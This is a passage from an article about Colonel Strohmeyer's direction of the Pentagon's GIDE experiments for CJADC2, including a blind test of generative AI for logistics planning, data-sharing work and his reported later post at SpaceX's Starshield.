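At CDAO in 2024, Strohmeyer was director of GIDE and chief of the division responsible for CJADC2 experimentation. He was still on active duty. At a public event on 26 March, he introduced himself as a colonel with 23 years in the Air Force, according to CSIS's transcript, *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024).

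### An experiment every 90 days

The US military usually tests its forces in large exercises held every 12 to 18 months. Strohmeyer considered these important but thought people learned from them too slowly. Gregory Allen, who hosted the CSIS event, pointed out that most service members change jobs about every two years. An officer might therefore take part in one large exercise and eight GIDEs during a posting.

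During an experiment, software engineers at the combatant commands, the headquarters below them and the Joint Staff sat next to the staff officers who were using their tools. The engineers could hear from the officers what was not working and see for themselves how the code affected the officers' work. The team tried to apply what it learned within 24 hours, and revised its plans again before the next experiment.

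This made it hard to predict far ahead what an experiment would contain. Strohmeyer told DefenseScoop in March that he could predict GIDE 10, then four weeks away, with 80 to 90 percent accuracy. His estimate fell to about 60 percent for GIDE 11 and about 40 percent for GIDE 12, at the end of the year. He admitted that this was awkward for a department used to fixing its requirements in detail.

By May he had decided that even 90 days was too long to wait, so the team added weekly "mini-GIDEs", in which users worked on a narrower task and reported gaps in the data and faults in the software.

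Strohmeyer said the team had to slow down "considerably" because the 2024 budget was late. The fiscal year began on 1 October 2023, but Congress passed the Pentagon's funding only days before the CSIS event. Until then the department relied on stopgap funding, which generally does not allow new projects. GIDE 9 still went ahead, so the team was probably delayed mostly in getting tools to the commands, which he said it could now do faster.

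### The GIDE 9 logistics test

GIDE 9 began in late February 2024 and ended the week before the CSIS event. CDAO combined it with Project Convergence, a very large Army-led experiment with new technology. GIDE 9 included the most careful test of AI publicly described from the series.

The test concerned moving supplies and support units from one place to another, which is routine work but can take a large staff hundreds of hours. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tested generative AI to draft supply plans* lists the kinds of questions that staff have to answer:

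- what the front-line forces need, from food and fuel to bridging equipment
- who has it now, and where
- which combination of aircraft, trains, ships and trucks would deliver it fastest, most cheaply or most safely
- which ports, roads and bridges can take the load, and whether they are still intact that morning

Several combatant commands took part. One team of staff officers used a generative AI tool and another followed the usual process. The test was single-blind, meaning the assessors did not know which team had produced which results. This design is meant to stop assessors from favouring the method they expect to do better.

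The tool needed data from many organisations. Staff normally had to retype long columns of figures from one system into another, and some wrote details on sticky notes. CDAO was trying to replace this with a "data mesh", which connects databases without moving them and adds a catalogue of their contents. A single central database would have cost too much, and one failure could have taken everything down. With the mesh, one command could see another's live logistics or munitions data, which it might previously have had to request by email.

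GIDE 9 also tried keeping a backup of vital data at every point in the network, so that units could keep fighting if jamming, hacking or an attack cut them off. However, the copies would start to go out of date as soon as a unit lost its connection.

Strohmeyer said the AI did well when users gave it a narrow request, such as finding recent changes to the roads in a particular area. It could also show its sources so a person could check them. He described its output as "initial content creation, not the final answer", meaning a draft for staff to correct and decide on. He was following Task Force Lima, the Pentagon's generative AI group, whose first rule was that a human is always accountable. Navy Captain Xavier Lugo, who led the task force, said officers could not blame Google or OpenAI for what they submitted. Lugo also wanted tools that could run inside the military's own networks, which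 would help keep secrets out of a company's training data.

Strohmeyer had said that the language models CDAO tried in 2023 were not ready. He later said that generative AI had "a lot of value" for certain uses, and was neither a panacea nor a "Pandora's Box of evil". But two months after that, he said there was "a long ways to go" before such models could reliably extract data from reports and slides.

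CDAO does not appear to have published any scores from the test. It also has not said which model it used, how many officers took part, how long each team needed or what the assessors were grading. When Strohmeyer gave his verdict, his team was still reviewing the feedback. Breaking Defense reported that the supply officers saw huge potential in the tool, but did not quote any of them.

Even good scores would need careful interpretation. AI-written text is often recognisable, so the assessors may have guessed which plans came from the tool. A bigger problem is that the published accounts do not specify whether the other team could use the data mesh. If it could not, the AI team had better data as well as different software, and the data might have contributed more to a better plan than the software did.

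### The first working version of CJADC2

*Pentagon Concludes 9th Global Information Dominance Experiment for CJADC2* (Cooper, 2024) describes the "minimum viable capability" that Hicks had declared ready in February as a combination of live data, software applications, working military networks and new procedures. It attributes the delivery of this capability to GIDE 9, probably by mistake, since Hicks made the announcement before GIDE 9 began and Strohmeyer said the capability was delivered in GIDE 8.

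Strohmeyer described the four experiments of 2023 as a sequence. GIDE 5 tested whether the department could run experiments on this scale, GIDE 6 and 7 refined the tools, and in GIDE 8 staff judged whether the result helped them with their daily work. Albon (2024) reported in *Pentagon to expand industry pool for CJADC2 experimentation* that more than 20 companies contributed.

It is not entirely clear how much the first version covered. Strohmeyer said CDAO had fielded it for two kinds of task, presumably the global integration and joint fires that Executive Gov (2023) listed as the aims of GIDE 8. Martell's testimony mentioned only the first, so the joint fires part may have been less complete. In September 2024 Strohmeyer said that "several elements" were in use in real operations, but he did not say which ones or where. He told MeriTalk that "minimum viable" meant "performant", or working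 well enough to use, rather than perfect.

Allen asked whether permanent programmes now paid for the tools. VanHerck had left the problem of permanent funding unsolved in 2021. Strohmeyer replied that CJADC2 was mostly software and would develop differently from hardware, and that parts of CDAO could begin to act "a little bit like a program office". He did not name any permanent programme.

CDAO took some steps in this direction over the next few months. In May it announced Open DAGIR, a scheme for buying software from many companies while the government keeps ownership of its data. CDAO had previously approached a limited group of companies for each experiment. On 16 July it held its first GIDE industry day, in Reston, Virginia, to attract more companies, according to a CDAO press release (2024). Radha Plumb, who headed the office by then, said tools that did well in an experiment could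 go on to normal purchasing.

In DefenseScoop's *How the Pentagon will advance its CJADC2 experiments — with allies — next year* (2024), Daniel Holtzman, CDAO's chief information officer, explained why this mattered by comparing software to a new gun. Users will do whatever they must to get the gun, he said, but after the first six bullets they need more ammunition, cleaning equipment and a training range.

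GAO found in April 2025 that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide its spending on CJADC2 or measure progress. The department had requested more than $1.4 billion for this work in fiscal year 2025. Without a framework, it is hard to judge how far the first version brought the Pentagon towards its goal.

### Many applications instead of one picture

O'Shaughnessy's original plan included a single common operating picture for every level of command. In a May 2024 webinar, someone asked Strohmeyer how close the Pentagon was to having one. He said that commanders already had tools for combining very different sets of data, but that the goal was not "one Common Operating Picture to rule them all".

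Breaking Defense's *CJADC2* (2024) reported that Strohmeyer wanted a mix of applications that all used the same data. A four-star commander, a mid-ranking staff officer and a junior leader in the field have different jobs, and he thought each knew best what software they needed. CDAO would provide some standard tools, companies would build others, and eventually even junior personnel would make their own.

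Getting the data was the harder part. The team first had to find out where the data was, who owned it and whether the owner would share it. Then the team often had to convert it, because an Army system might not be able to read a Navy file.

Strohmeyer preferred to share data through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data from another in a form it can use. The Pentagon had tried to define a single format for everyone, an effort that he said "just kept on going down the rabbit trail". Any organisation that wanted to join GIDE had to open its data through an API or another automatic translation tool.

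This approach means nobody has to wait for the whole department to agree on one design, but it has drawbacks that the reported remarks do not cover. Two headquarters with different software could filter or rank the same data differently and so disagree about what is happening, which is the problem CJADC2 is meant to solve. Somebody would also have to maintain each homemade application after the officer who wrote it moved to another job.

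### GIDE 10, 11 and 12

Strohmeyer organised the 2024 experiments around three lines of work:

- global integration, continued from 2023
- joint kill chains, which connect the services' data at each step from finding a target to striking it
- allied and partner integration, which had been a side effort in 2023

He planned GIDE 10 for about four weeks after GIDE 9 because it had to coincide with other big exercises. It was to cover all three lines, with participants from all 11 combatant commands. GIDE 11 would follow in June and supply tools for Valiant Shield, an Indo-Pacific Command exercise in which the military expected to run a real-time test of a prototype called the Joint Fires Network.

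Both experiments took place. In May, Breaking Defense counted six experiments since the restart, which would include GIDE 10, and CDAO's industry day in July covered lessons from GIDE 5 to 11. Very little is known about the results. Albon noted that the theme of each experiment is generally classified.

On 12 September 2024 Strohmeyer said GIDE 12 was about 45 days away, which would put it in late October. He expected allies to play a much larger part. He said in DefenseScoop's *What’s unique about the CDAO’s upcoming Global Information Dominance Experiment* (2024) that technical problems with sharing data had forced the other Five Eyes countries to "watch from a distance" in the last few experiments. In GIDE 12, some data would pass between the countries automatically.

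This seems to conflict with his February remark that American and British participants had successfully shared data in GIDE 8. Both statements could be true if the earlier sharing was limited to certain data, or worked with Britain but not with the others.

GIDE 12 was also meant to test a replacement for planning by slides and emails, which Strohmeyer's team had found to be slow in 2023. He wanted commands and allies to agree on a plan digitally within minutes, early enough to deter an enemy.

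Better software could remove only some of the delay. GAO found that overly restrictive classification was a significant obstacle to sharing command data, and the officials it interviewed did not know of anyone working on a solution. CJADC2 leaders told the auditors that such problems were outside their authority.

Later experiments were to lead up to a voyage by a British carrier strike group in 2025. Holtzman said the group would cross the areas of three US combatant commands and work with four partner countries on the way out, then do the same on the way back. The aim was to connect a new partner quickly, without spending a year and a half building and approving a new system. It is unclear how much of this plan CDAO carried out.

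No results from GIDE 12 appear to be public. It presumably went ahead, because CDAO called its April 2025 experiment GIDE 13.

### Leaving CDAO, and the reported SpaceX post

DefenseScoop gave Strohmeyer an award for his work on the series, probably in 2023 or 2024, when he was directing it. His last known public appearance as a CDAO official was on 12 September 2024, when he discussed GIDE 12 at an industry event in Arlington, Virginia.

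There is no public record of when he left CDAO or of a retirement date from the Air Force. He could have retired at any time from about 2021, since officers normally qualify after 20 years of active service. By 31 March 2025 another official, Lindsey Sheppard, was describing the experiments in public, which may mean that Strohmeyer had left. But Sheppard directed CDAO's Advanced Command and Control Accelerator and could have spoken about the experiments while he was still there.

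The only evidence of a later job is an undated profile on The Org. It lists Strohmeyer as program director for applied AI and sensing at Starshield, SpaceX's government satellite business. SpaceX's job advertisement *Mission Integration Engineer, AI (Starshield)* describes Starshield as designed for government use, with an initial focus on observing the Earth, communications and carrying customers' equipment on its satellites.

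The post is plausible because the work would suit someone who had spent years combining sensor data for military staffs. Some checkable facts in the profile are also correct, including his Academy class and his time at Pacific Air Forces. However, its biography describes him as "recently" a fellow at CSIS and omits CDAO, so the text probably dates from about 2022, with the job title added later. No known statement from SpaceX, the Air Force or Strohmeyer confirms the post. If he holds it, he has almost certainly left active duty.

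### GIDE in 2025 and 2026

The experiments continued, with others speaking for them publicly in Strohmeyer's place. In March 2025 Sheppard announced GIDE X, a set of smaller experiments to fix particular technical problems between the main ones, MeriTalk reported. GIDE 13 took place with Project Convergence in April, and CDAO left some of its data-sharing equipment with forces in the Pacific afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO leaves edge data mesh nodes behind with Indo-Pacom* (2025). A defence official said GIDE 14 would follow during other exercises in the region. CDAO has since moved under the Pentagon's research and engineering chief. In July 2026 its website still described GIDE as a quarterly series run with the Joint Staff, but the site's *CJADC2* page did not name a director.
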